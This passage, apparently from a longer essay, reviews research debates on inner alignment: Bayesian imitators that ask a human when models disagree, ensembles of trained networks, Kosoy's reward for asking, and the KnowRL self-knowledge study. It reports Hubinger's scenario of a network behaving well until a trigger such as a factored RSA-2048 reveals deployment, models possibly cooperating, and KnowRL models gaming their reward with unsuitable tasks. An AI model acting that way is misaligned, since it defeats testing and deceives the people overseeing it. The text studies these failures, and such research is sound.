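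Hubinger objects that the models might cooperate. Cohen thinks this is unlikely, because they never interact and any model that let the others go first would benefit just as much. This part of the argument is an unproven claim about how the models would behave. The designer can avoid depending on it by never raising $\alpha$ in response to complaints, but then has to accept however many queries the program makes.

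### Networks that keep no list of models

The proofs about consensus and posteriors describe a learner that keeps track of many possible humans. A trained neural network has one set of weights, and training adjusts them step by step without recording the alternatives. Demski argues that not recording them is the most important way deep learning saves computation, and that it is hard to see how the consensus algorithm could do the same.

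One substitute is to ask the human when several separately trained networks disagree. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* estimates how many networks this requires. If each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model, about ten runs give a reasonable chance that at least one is safe. If the chance is 0.01%, it takes about 10,000 runs. For 99% confidence, the first case takes 44 runs and the second about 46,000.

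These calculations assume the runs succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if networks trained in the same way make the same errors. Hubinger cites evidence that larger networks vary even less from run to run.

The safe model also has to predict at least as well as the others, or the learner may drop it. In Demski's example, a safe model includes a woman's views on flowers, and a harmful one includes her views on butter. If butter becomes important in her life for a while, the safe model can lose so much weight that it drops out of the top 100. Cohen replies that a full class would contain both safe and harmful models with each set of views, so only their relative weights matter. He admits that a practical method for proposing models might miss the safe version.

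A commenter suggests sampling 100 models from an approximate posterior instead, which takes only one training run. This is closer to query by committee than to the Bayesian imitator, and it usually misses models with low posterior weight. If the accurate model of the manager has a weight of 0.0001, there is only a 1% chance that it is among the 100 samples, whereas the Bayesian imitator would keep it whenever $\alpha$ was below 0.0001.

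Kosoy proposes training a network to decide for itself when to ask, using artificial environments drawn from a prior. The designer knows the true probability $q_i$ of each outcome in these environments and can compare it with the network's prediction $p_i$. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggests a reward of 0 for asking and, for predicting,

$$1-(1-\delta)\max_i\frac{p_i+\epsilon}{q_i+\epsilon}.$$

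This reward is positive only if the network doesn't overestimate any outcome by much. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the reward is $-8.9$ if the network gives a 1% probability to a reply the manager would never send. Like the minimum rule, the formula mainly penalizes giving a reply too much probability. Kosoy calls it "probably not quite right" and offers it as a direction for research.

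According to Kosoy, testing such a network on $n$ artificial environments would reduce its probability of failure to the order of $1/n$. But this probability is an average over the prior. If a network passes a million tests without a failure, its average failure rate is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. The limit for a particular manager is this average divided by her prior weight, which is 30% if her weight is one in 100,000. If her weight is one in a billion, the tests give no useful limit.

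Hubinger objects that a network can behave differently after deployment. It might act well until its input shows that someone has factored RSA-2048, a number that nobody had factored at the time. The designer can't supply the factors in a test, so no test would reveal the change. Kosoy answers that the network couldn't detect deployment if the real environment came from the same distribution as the artificial ones. Hubinger doesn't think a competitive system can meet this condition, because its access to internet text would reveal the difference.

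The participants also disagree about how much the existing proofs contribute. Hubinger believes most of the existential risk comes from the lack of worst-case guarantees for deep learning. Kosoy considers that a separate problem and expects any effective learning method to resemble Bayesian learning closely enough for similar theorems to apply, though someone would have to prove this for each method. Cohen says neural networks lack error bounds and suggests that Gated Linear Networks, which have them, may be a safer basis.

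Cohen describes his result as reducing inner alignment to the problem of extracting diverse models from a neural network. He points to a related problem that a 2016 paper by Taylor and co-authors, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calls "inductive ambiguity identification", which means getting a learner to notice when its training data don't determine the right answer. He argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that the best theoretical solution is still the most promising place to look for a practical one. Demski replies that people he knows have worked on the consensus algorithm for much longer than the ten hours Cohen mentions and concluded that it leads nowhere.

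### Can a language model judge when to ask?

Without a list of models to compare, a designer could let a language model decide whether it is competent to handle a message. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tested how consistently two small models judged their own abilities. Each model wrote tasks it classed as feasible or infeasible for itself, then classified them again. Llama 3.1 8B was accurate in 34% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 39%. Today's leading systems are much larger, so these figures may not apply to them, but *KnowRL* also cites earlier research in which even the best models misjudged their competence more than a fifth of the time.

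They then trained the models to be more consistent. For each task, a model judged eight separate times whether it could do the task, and the reward was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, accuracy had risen to 43% for Llama and 48% for Qwen. On a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56% to 63% and from 62% to 68%. The models had almost stopped improving by the end.

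This method resembles the consensus algorithm, but all eight verdicts come from the same network. If that network is confidently wrong about a task, all eight can agree, and training then rewards the mistake. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, because the models learned to raise their reward by writing them.

Confidence scores, which Plaut describes as poorly calibrated in chat models, can help a program choose which messages to ask about, but they don't guarantee a limit on how often it will be wrong without asking. For example, if 100 of 10,000 messages are beyond the program's competence and it recognizes 80 of them, it will still handle 20 alone. This estimate assumes that later messages resemble the test messages, and it doesn't identify which 20 the program will miss.
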